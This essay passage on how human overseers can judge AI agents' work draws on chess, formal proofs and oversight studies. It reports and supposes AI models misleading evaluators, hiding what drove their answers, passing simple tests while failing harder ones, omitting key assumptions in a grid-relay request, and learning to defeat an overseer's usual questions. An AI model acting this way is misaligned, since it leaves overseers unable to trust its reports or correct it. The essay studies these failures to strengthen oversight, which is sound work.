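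Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived. This doesn't mean people could never learn the rest of what AlphaZero knows, because many of the candidates were familiar ideas or applied to a single position. The third step also tested whether another network could learn a concept, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that people may find different things easy.

The four grandmasters were among the best players in the world. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the lines it had calculated, and finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

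| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning the concepts. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because their notes on the later puzzles often mentioned AlphaZero's move even though they then chose a different one.

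In one example, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, where the opponent would want to chase it away with a pawn, and then brought it back to the good square. The pawn move weakens the defences around the opponent's king, though it looks harmless. In one line that AlphaZero calculated, it could give up its queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game. After seeing these lines, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on the concept beforehand, and solved two of the four new ones afterwards.

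Another concept was to use extra space on the board while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to hold on to the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the general rules human players learn, such as getting the king to safety early, keep them from considering some of AlphaZero's plans.

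The grandmasters received only positions and moves from AlphaZero, with no reasons and no names for the concepts. The researchers could partly relate the concepts to ideas that players already had words for, and found that the one in the bishop example was closely connected with gaining space. But the grandmasters had to work out the rest from examples, which they could do because they already knew so much chess. An overseer who looked through a dozen of an agent's best database changes would be unlikely to work out what the changes had in common.

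The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. That is reasonable in chess, where a program can prove its strength by winning games. An overseer usually has no such record for an agent, so she could pick up its mistakes along with its concepts. The method may be more useful to her indirectly. If practitioners learn a machine's concepts and start to discuss them, the concepts enter the practice language, where an outsider like her can learn them.

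### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues accepted that some of AlphaZero's knowledge might need a new language, but avoided the problem by choosing players who could generalize from a few positions. Been Kim, who worked on the chess study, later addressed the problem directly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that because people and machines have different concepts, people should coin new words, both for human concepts they want to teach machines and for machine concepts they need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

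To show that this could work, the researchers taught a language model new words. One let them control the length of its answers, and another made its answers more varied.

In Galison's terms, the words that a person and a model share for features of the model's answers, such as length or variety, are a jargon. The person knows what effect a term has, but can't learn from the term how the model produces it. Anyone can check the effect of a term for length by counting the words in the answers. Variety is harder to measure, but people can still compare the answers and see whether they differ.

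Nobody could check a word in the same way if it named a concept that only the machine has. Suppose engineers noticed that the hospital's agent handled some database changes with special care, found no existing term for what these changes had in common, and made up a word for them. The overseer could ask whether a new change was of this kind, and after a few months she might know that such changes often went wrong. She could use the word successfully without understanding it, as some of the laser builders copied a metal frame without knowing why it mattered.

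But she would depend on the agent to apply the word correctly, since nobody else could. Whenever a new model replaced the old one, she would have to check whether the word still meant the same thing. She might also easily forget, after using the word every day, that she had never known what it meant.

### Statements that a computer can check

Mathematicians have a shared language that requires much less trust in the other side. In a formal language such as Lean, a person or an AI system writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, and a program checks that every step of the proof follows. A reader who trusts the program has to understand only the definitions and the statement to know what has been proved. This is close to what an overseer wants, because she can know what the agent has achieved even when its work is beyond her.

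But reading a statement correctly can be hard. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who uses Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks right, but the theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, though Lean accepts it as properly written.

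Nobody could prove this version, so anyone who tried would discover the mistake. A mistake that weakens the theorem, such as leaving out a condition, is more dangerous. An AI system may prove the weaker theorem, the program will confirm the proof, and nothing will warn the reader that the result is less than she thinks.

An expert in Lean would spot the problem with the two-line version at once, but some statements are very long. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of Lean to state, in addition to the definitions in Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and some of them describe the sporadic groups, which are exceptions that fit into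 no larger family. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If one of the groups were wrong, the list would probably be incomplete, so it would be impossible to prove it complete.

A checked proof is sometimes of a different theorem from the one a reader would expect. OpenAI's release of October 2026 included 722 papers, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

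Even running the program can be difficult. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author refused to comment on the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that could let a false proof through. These problems are less serious for an overseer than a misleading statement, because she can ask someone with a bigger computer to run the check, or run it with a second program.

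### The Yang–Mills committee

The clearest example of people and a proof checker dividing the work comes from physics. Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Finding such a proof is a large part of one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models produced such a proof in Lean.

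OpenAI took its result to physicists, who had neither expected nor asked for it. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* announced that David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics would chair a group to interpret the result. The group's five-member committee decided to examine the proof before letting anyone else see it, and the wait frustrated many mathematicians. Lausson (2026) reports in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that the committee put the proof online in the second week of November, though a part was still missing.

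In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, one of a series of statements, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that their committee was checking whether the definitions and the statement of the problem matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean version matched the version in ordinary mathematical language. The committee did not spend this time going through the proof line by line, since Lean could do that.

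The definitions and the statement did need the committee's attention. On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak". Proving it would not have established that the theory OpenAI's models had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, a correct proof that a shape has four equal sides does not establish that it is a square, because it could be a diamond. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

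Lean could not have detected this problem, because the logic was valid. Finding it took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and could tell that the test left something out. A reader who knew Lean but not the physics would have seen that the proof was valid and the theorem had the right name, but would not have noticed the omission.

The committee also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction builds on. A proof checker doesn't check for this, because a formal proof has to contain every logical step but doesn't have to record who first thought of it. To judge whether the credit is fair, someone has to know who did what and which ideas were new at the time. That knowledge is close to the domain-specific discrimination that Collins found so hard to acquire from outside. An overseer may not care who deserves credit for a method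 of changing databases, but if she knew where the agent's method came from, she could ask how it had worked for the people who used it before.

The committee spent weeks on a proof whose every step a computer had already checked. Its members concluded that a short, fixed delay before release is valuable because it lets a proof appear with an account of what it does and does not establish. But they did not think they should set such a policy themselves, and they wanted the physics community to discuss it first. Until then, they would release OpenAI's remaining material as it arrived, mark it as unassessed and list the problems they already knew about. An overseer could use a similar label for work that a computer had checked but whose definitions nobody had examined, so that people would not mistake one kind of check for the other.

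### Stating the assumptions

Physicists accept most results in theoretical physics on the basis of trusted arguments rather than proofs, and for many of these results nobody is close to a rigorous proof. *Axioms for physical reasoning* (Douglas, 2026) proposes a way to check part of such an argument. Douglas listed a few physical assumptions, named each one, and used Lean to check that the result followed from them. He did this for the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result about a relative of Yang–Mills theory with extra symmetry. He completed only the simplest case and outlined the more general one.

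This approach might suit the hospital better than a proof that a change is safe, which nobody could write. The agent could list what it was assuming, for example:

- last night's backup is complete
- no other program will write to the database during the change
- the wards can work from printed lists for ten minutes

A program would then check that no patient's record could be lost if these assumptions held. The overseer could ask a database engineer about the first two and judge the third herself.

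Lean accepts a proof only if everything the proof relies on is a definition, an established result or a stated assumption. This matters because unstated assumptions caused so much trouble in the laser laboratories, where neither side knew what it had left out. But Lean can't check whether an assumption is true, and a definition can also hide an assumption. If the agent defines a record as "lost" only when every copy has gone, a backed-up record that no nurse can open does not count as lost.

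### Errors in the experts' answers

A single number can also serve as a shared language, as the dispute over counting curves on a quintic threefold showed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used numbers to compare AI agents with physicists. Specialists in different areas contributed 50 unpublished problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 per problem.

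Physicists can often write the same answer as many different formulas, which makes answers hard to compare. The researchers therefore added specific values to the problems so that the answers would be numbers. One problem was to calculate how fast axions, hypothetical particles, would turn into light inside a solid material. The researchers specified the interaction strength, the material's properties, and the axion's speed and mass. They asked for the rate in two cases, and nobody was likely to guess the right numbers.

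Several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers seemed wrong at first because the specialists who had contributed those problems had made subtle mistakes in their own solutions. The researchers found the mistakes when they looked more closely and consulted the specialists, who then corrected their solutions. The agent's answer was right in every case.

As with the curves, the mismatch gave people a reason to look again but did not show who was right. The specialists had to work that out from their knowledge of the problem. An overseer who simply trusted them would have rejected correct answers.

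Agreement was weaker evidence here than for the curves, because the answers were less independent. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their problems, and different AI models sometimes made the same mistake. In a problem about four-dimensional black holes, two of the other agents used formulas from a published paper on five dimensions without adapting them. When the researchers turned off web search, three agents working on this problem calculated lengths instead of the areas they needed.

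A numerical answer also depends on conventions that people may forget to mention. In two problems, the researchers discovered after the final runs that they had not fully specified the conventions, so they had to accept answers based on the agents' different choices. An agent can also answer a slightly different question from the one people asked. In one problem, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data the problem specified. In both situations, the overseer would see a precise answer with no sign that it depended on an unexpected choice.

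Checking a numerical answer doesn't show whether the question was worth asking. Chandra and colleagues point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after people have built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something they can calculate. In their experience, agents that come up with their own problems tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting, and agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one proves too hard. They acknowledge that they can't quantify these impressions and that others may have had different experiences.

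### Who writes the statement

Formal statements are the most trustworthy of these languages, but they work only when people can say exactly what they want. Mathematicians usually can, though they needed a committee for Yang–Mills theory, whereas a hospital often can't. The overseer and the agent could agree on a formal rule that no patient's record may be unavailable for more than five minutes, and a program could check whether a proposed change followed it. But five minutes without a record might be harmless at noon and dangerous during a shift handover, and the danger might also differ between wards. A formal statement can't settle which outages the hospital should accept, because that depends on what the nurses are doing and how much risk the hospital is willing to take.

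People can still formalize part of such a decision, and usually should. If a program has confirmed that no records will be lost, the overseer can spend her time on the wards' needs. But people may come to mistake the formalized part for the whole decision, because a report that every check has passed looks complete even though it leaves out the questions nobody could formalize.

It also matters who writes the statement. If the overseer lets the agent define the terms because it knows more about databases, the agent might define them in whatever way makes its results easiest to prove or describe, even without intending to deceive. OpenAI had no obvious reason to want a weak test for its Yang–Mills proof, since the stronger tests also succeeded, but the first version still left out something essential. An overseer is less likely than the committee to notice such an omission, because she knows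 less about the agent's field than the committee's members know about physics.

She could instead write the statement before the agent starts work, or ask someone fluent in both databases and hospital routine to write it. Then the agent could not adjust the definitions to suit its results. But if she writes the statement herself, it might be too weak, because she doesn't know everything that can go wrong in a database. The agent could suggest conditions she had missed, as long as she decided which ones to include.

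She could also test a statement against past accidents. Suppose a change last year locked nurses out of the records for an hour without losing any data. If that change would have satisfied the new statement, the statement is too weak, and she can discover this without knowing how the database works. This test covers only the kinds of failure someone remembers, so she would have to ask both the nurses and the engineers what has gone wrong before.

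## What a fluent overseer could judge in an agent's request

Past accidents help an overseer only with remembered failures, and an agent will eventually ask for something that resembles none of them. Fluency should be most useful then, because a fluent overseer can ask questions that nobody thought to put on a form. How much it would help depends on what she has to judge.

### A request before a storm

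Suppose an agent runs the electricity grid of a rural region, and a storm is due overnight. On each power line, a relay measures the current. A short circuit, such as one caused by a branch falling across the wires, usually draws a very large current, and the relay then disconnects the line. The relays on two important lines are set to disconnect them at 1,000 amps. At two in the afternoon, the agent asks its overseer for permission to raise the setting to 1,300 amps until morning.

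It explains that the storm will probably bring down other lines. These two would then have to carry more power, and their current could reach 1,050 amps without anything being wrong with them. The relays would disconnect them anyway and black out 40,000 homes. The agent has simulated 5,000 versions of the storm with the new setting. In every one, the relays disconnected the lines that had short circuits and no others.

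All of this is true, but the agent assumed in its simulations that a small power station at the far end of the lines would be running, and the station is closed for maintenance this week. A power station feeds extra current into a nearby short circuit. With the station off, a short circuit at the far end would draw only about 1,200 amps, which is enough to trigger the relays now but not after the change. A fallen wire could then stay live across a road.

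This is an invented case with simplified numbers, and real grids have backup protection. But it contains six separate things for the overseer to decide:

1. Is the question well posed? The agent asks only about the setting, but the company could also ask a large factory to use less power overnight.
2. Do the reasons hold together?
3. What did the agent leave out? Here it was the closed power station.
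4. How uncertain is the agent? It ran 5,000 simulations, but they all relied on the same assumption.
5. Is the result acceptable? Even with the right figures, somebody has to weigh a blackout against the risk of a live wire on the ground.
6. Is the agent trying to mislead her? It may have overlooked the closed station, or it may have known and kept quiet.

The practitioners in this case are the protection engineers, who choose relay settings for a living. Nobody has tested overseers on requests like this one, but the evidence about fluent outsiders and contact languages suggests roughly what each kind of person could settle:

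| | Novice | User of a contact language | Fluent overseer | Protection engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question well posed? | No | If the form asks for alternatives | Usually | Yes |
| Do the reasons hold together? | Only if they plainly conflict | Whether every required part is there | Yes, apart from the calculations | Yes |
| What is missing? | No | What the form's designers foresaw | What engineers often talk about | Most things, if she looks |
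| How uncertain is the agent? | Only what it reports | What it reports, in agreed terms | Which assumptions matter most | She can recalculate |
| Is the result acceptable? | Yes, if someone explains the consequences | Yes, if the terms are precise | Yes, and she needs less explained | Yes, if she knows the region |
| Is the agent misleading her? | Rarely | If an answer conflicts with a record | If its answers conflict with each other | If a technical claim is false |

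A form could do better here than a fluent person if an engineer had once added a question about which power stations were out of service. A new overseer could then catch the mistake in a minute. Without that question, she would see a complete form and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

Now suppose the fluent overseer has spent two years talking with protection engineers and has often heard them say that they worry more about small short circuits than large ones, because a relay might miss the small ones. So she asks the agent what the smallest short circuit is that the relays would have to detect, and which power stations it assumed would be running. Collins did something similar when he asked Barry Barish whether the prototype had been power-recycled. The overseer can't calculate the 1,200 amps herself, but when she compares the agent's list of stations with the maintenance schedule and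 finds a difference, she knows that it matters and that she should telephone an engineer.

She would also be harder to impress with 5,000 successful simulations. Collins and Evans recall two public demonstrations that many witnesses did not know how to interpret. In one, a train crashed into a nuclear fuel flask without damaging it, and in the other, a plane carrying a fuel designed to resist fire burst into flames. People have to know which conditions a test covered to learn anything from it, and someone who has listened to engineers argue about tests is more likely to ask about those conditions.

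Fluency matters least for judging whether the result is acceptable. Any overseer who lives in the region, fluent or not, may know that one of the lines crosses a school playground, something an engineer might not know.

### When the reasons are not the real reasons

The second question is complicated because an agent's reasons can be perfectly coherent and still have little to do with how it reached its conclusion. This problem does not arise in the same way with human experts.

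Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with three AI models and 100 medical exam questions. They asked each model to answer and explain its reasoning step by step, then removed the information behind one step at a time and asked again. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer. When the researchers added hints that pointed to a wrong answer, the models followed them 74% to 85% of the time, and two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations.

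These were models from 2025, and an answer can have more than one good reason, so removing one may not change the answer. The hints are stronger evidence because someone reading the explanation could not have known what produced the answer. Similarly, the grid agent might request the new setting because its developers rewarded it for avoiding blackouts, but give sound engineering reasons for it. A fluent overseer could judge those reasons but would still not know why the agent made the request.

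### What fluency would be worth

Suppose an overseer receives 100 requests, 10 of them unsound. Suppose also that every kind of overseer approves 90% of the sound requests, but a novice approves 80% of the unsound ones and a fluent overseer approves 40%. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

| Overseer | Sound requests approved | Unsound requests approved | Unsound share of approvals |
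|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Novice | 81 | 8 | 9.0% |
| Fluent | 81 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Fluent, after the agent learns to make unsound requests sound right | 81 | 8 | 9.0% |

The novice achieves very little. Approving everything would let through only two more unsound requests, and would also approve the nine sound ones she refuses. Before review, the odds that a request is sound are 9 to 1. The novice's approval raises them to about 10 to 1 (9 × 0.9/0.8), and the fluent overseer's raises them to about 20 to 1 (9 × 0.9/0.4).

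Fluency would also make better use of an engineer's time. Suppose each overseer consults an engineer, who is always right, about every request she would otherwise refuse. The novice sends 11 requests, of which 2 are unsound, and the fluent overseer sends 15, of which 6 are unsound. The engineer approves the sound requests from both overseers but never sees the 8 unsound ones that the novice approved or the 4 that the fluent overseer approved. Knowing when to call a practitioner helps only with requests that the overseer doubts.

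In the last row, the overseer is still as fluent as before, but her fluency no longer gives her any advantage. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive her. If its developers train it to win approval, it will learn whatever wins approval, including answers to the questions she usually asks.

### Two early experiments

AI researchers have studied similar problems under the name "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems that can do more than their supervisors. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and let them chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a short story of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

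| | People alone | Best version of the model | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions about a story | 49% | 67% | 77% |

Participants found good ways to question the model. They asked for definitions and single facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them early. They turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could check.

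These results look encouraging for overseers who know how to ask questions, though each came from only four people, and they learned the right answer after every question, which an overseer seldom does. Help from the model also raised their confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. On the exam questions where their combined vote carried 99% confidence, they were right only 81% of the time. Some had accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to doubt them.

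Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a model on people's judgements. They used it to train small models to answer questions about stories or write programs, then asked people to judge answers and programs from before and after training. The models hardly became more accurate, but people approved of their work more often.

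For the stories, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after one version of the training, up from 41% before, and 70% after another, up from 47%. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. If the fluent overseer approved 65% of unsound requests instead of 40%, unsound requests would make up 7.4% of her approvals instead of 4.7%.

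Judging the programs is closer to the overseer's problem. The ten judges were computing or electronics students who could program in Python, and they could run the programs and write their own tests. After the model was trained, they accepted 18 percentage points more of the faulty programs. The model had learned to write programs that passed the simple tests such judges usually tried but failed harder ones. Its programs had also become harder to read.

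Wen and colleagues partly built this result into the training by rewarding the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, to imitate the judges' habits. The judges also had only ten minutes per program and three minutes per story question, so an overseer with an afternoon might do better. But the experiment shows how an agent could get around a fluent overseer. If she always asks about closed power stations, the agent can learn to mention them reassuringly, and its next unsound request will have a fault she doesn't ask about.

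### Checking answers from outside a field

Later research was less encouraging about questioning a model. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reexamined Bowman's data and suggested a simpler explanation for the good results. People may have answered the questions they already understood and accepted the model's answers to the rest. On the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

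Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that few participants would know anything about: contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four questions each and taught them the questioning methods from the earlier study. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for people who had talked with it, so they would have done better to accept its first answers.

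In 72 conversations, however, someone reached the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the person got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. These people behaved as a good interviewer would, and most of them knew little about the subject. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception. The grid agent never contradicted itself, so someone could catch its mistake only by knowing what else mattered.

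In a second study, 106 people each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each one, they saw an AI model's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They were right 73% or 74% of the time, depending on whether the model had also suggested what to look up, while the model was right 75% of the time. The research made people more confident in the model's answers even when these were wrong. This research gave them something like primary source knowledge, and Collins and Evans would expect this result. An overseer who spends the afternoon reading about relays may likewise become more confident in the agent's request without getting better at judging it.

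People with slightly more background take part in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, in which Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested high-school graduates on problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose people who had studied enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, with one of several kinds of explanation. The reported figures imply these rates of acceptance:

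| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |

Seeing an argument for the answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning hardly changed how many wrong answers they accepted, and only arguments for and against lowered that number noticeably. Each group had only 25 people, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests a simple improvement to the grid agent's request, which is to include the best case against the change. Whoever wrote that case would have had a reason to look for a closed power station.

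### Comparing experts with non-experts

If fluency helps people judge AI work, they should judge it better as they learn more about a field. Studies comparing people with different amounts of expertise offer only weak evidence on whether this happens.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing reviewers along a scale of expertise. Three doctors looked for errors in a chatbot's answers to 70 real questions about medicines. A doctor with one year of experience reported errors in 46% of the answers, one with four years in 33%, and a specialist with 23 years in 56%. With only one doctor at each level, the differences could easily reflect temperament, and a doctor who reports more errors is not necessarily right about them. The chatbot, an early version of ChatGPT, was also much weaker than current systems.

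Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the same 90 AI answers to patients' questions. The laypeople's ratings were favourable throughout and differed little between the three models. But the physicians rated accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople rated how clear, useful and trustworthy the answers were, so the study can't show how much better the physicians were at finding mistakes. An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), found that laypeople rated AI answers that physicians considered inaccurate about as highly as answers from doctors. That is good evidence that novices judge such answers badly, but it doesn't show how much medical knowledge, between a novice's and a physician's, a person would need to judge them well.

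Practitioners do not always check carefully either. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* describes a 2026 study in which ten researchers tested an AI system that answered questions about scholarly papers. One knew the subject well enough to notice that an answer combined two states that cannot occur together. But only one of the ten checked the system's citations without being prompted. A protection engineer busy preparing for the storm might also miss the closed station.

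None of these experiments measured interactional expertise. Palod's participants could follow an explanation without being able to check the answer, much like a fluent overseer, but they had learned their science at school. Wen's programmers and Krichevsky's doctors practised the skill they were judging. Recchia and colleagues asked their online researchers about medical or legal experience, but did not ask how long they had spent talking with doctors or lawyers. Experience made no detectable difference. The best evidence about fluent judges still comes from the 2015 test, in which Collins separated specialists from outsiders about as well as the physicists did, but he was marking people's knowledge, not their proposals.

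The 40% figure assumed for the fluent overseer is therefore a guess. She would probably do better than a novice because she knows which questions to ask, but no experiment shows by how much.

### Judging by sound

Fluency is weaker evidence of expertise in an agent than in a person, though people who know a field's language may be tempted to trust anyone who speaks it well. Trusting a fluent person is often sensible, because it takes years to learn to talk like a protection engineer and most people who can are protection engineers. An agent can talk like one about anything, including a setting that would leave a live wire in the road. The altered model's fluent wrong answers about gravitational waves showed that the style of an answer reveals little about whether it is correct.

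*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much style can influence a verdict. Two AI models argued about who had committed the crime in a detective story, and 369 people each chose a culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add technical jargon, length or logical fallacies, or to put a favourable point early. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. Self-reported expertise did not protect people from this effect, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

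Jargon alone moved verdicts by 7.2 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers also kept only the rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon may have less effect. A fluent overseer should be better than these judges at noticing jargon that adds nothing, because she knows what the words mean. But she may find it harder to resist jargon that an engineer would use correctly.

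*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about references. Participants judged AI answers partly by their fluency and how they cited sources, and both could hide factual mistakes.

Even trained judges can lose their advantage when a model learns to imitate what they like. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), expert and lay judges compared passages by trained writers with AI imitations. At first, the experts preferred the human writing 38.7 percentage points more often than the lay judges did. After the AI was trained further on particular authors' books, the gap fell to 6.7 points, mostly because the experts changed their preferences. The researchers suggest that the experts had recognized AI writing by its clichés and awkward phrases, and that the further training removed these.

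The comparison with oversight is limited because a request that reads well to an expert can still be dangerous, while a passage that reads well may just be good writing. An overseer who has learned that poor requests tend to be vague or misuse a term should expect these signs to disappear first.

The strongest objection to fluency as a safeguard is that it can create false confidence. A fluent overseer may think she can judge a request that a novice, knowing she can't, might take to an engineer. Collins made this kind of mistake when he was sure that the physicists were wrong about gravity gradients. If a company cuts engineers because it has fluent overseers, its decisions could get worse.

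The company could guard against this by having an engineer check a random sample of approved requests, because nobody else will look at those again. In the example above, the engineer would find about one unsound request in 20 checks on average, or about two if the agent had learned to sound right. With numbers this small, it could take many months of checks to notice the change.

### Several overseers, or several machines

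Several fluent overseers could divide the job of spotting problems, with one who knows about relays, another about maintenance and a third about weather. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) applies a similar idea to specialists. When a question crosses several fields, there may be nobody who knows the right answer, but each specialist can often rule out a particular option. Researchers can combine these judgements to estimate a model's accuracy. Similarly, the person who handles maintenance could reject the grid agent's request without knowing what the relay setting should be.

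Groups can help even when none of their members is an expert. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two claims about technologies such as supersonic aircraft. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which might be right or wrong, people's accuracy went from 51% before the discussion to 49% after it. When two copies of the model argued for opposite claims, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Groups that read a debate and combined their answers by weighted voting went from 46% to 65%.

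These are real improvements, but random guessing would be right half the time, and the researchers had chosen participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. An overseer who still approved a third of the unsound requests would do little better than the fluent overseer in the calculation.

As with Goldman's two experts, a second overseer adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two fluent overseers each approve 40% of the unsound requests, and a change goes ahead only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, they will both approve 16% of these requests (0.4 × 0.4), so 1.6 of the 10 unsound requests get through instead of 4. Together they also refuse about 17 of the 90 sound requests instead of 9. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the chance that both approve an unsound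 request is 0.16 + 0.24ρ.

| Correlation between their mistakes | Unsound requests both approve, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.26 | 2.2 |
| 0.36 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 3.9 |

Overseers who learned from the same few engineers would probably have many of the same gaps. AI advisers can be even more alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.95 between the errors of repeated judgements by one family of small models, so a second opinion from such a model would be almost worthless. Errors are less correlated between models from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which used judgements read from the internal states of 15 models, reports an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

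Better models do not solve the problem, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found this. Each model would miss fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those it missed would also get past the other. An overseer can't tell from advisers' agreement whether they are right or share an error. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) adds that two models may agree with each other but not with what an expert would conclude.

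An AI adviser can be more useful as a critic than as another vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested critics on programming and logic problems, with weaker models as judges. Criticism helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. It did nothing when the judge treated the criticism as one more opinion to summarize. One independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate.

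Two advisers who saw only the agent's simulations would probably both miss the closed station, however different the advisers were. The overseer of the grid could instead use one adviser as a critic, giving it the maintenance schedule and the weather forecast and asking it for facts that would make the change unsafe. If it replied that the station was closed, she could telephone the station to check and would not have to decide which machine to believe.
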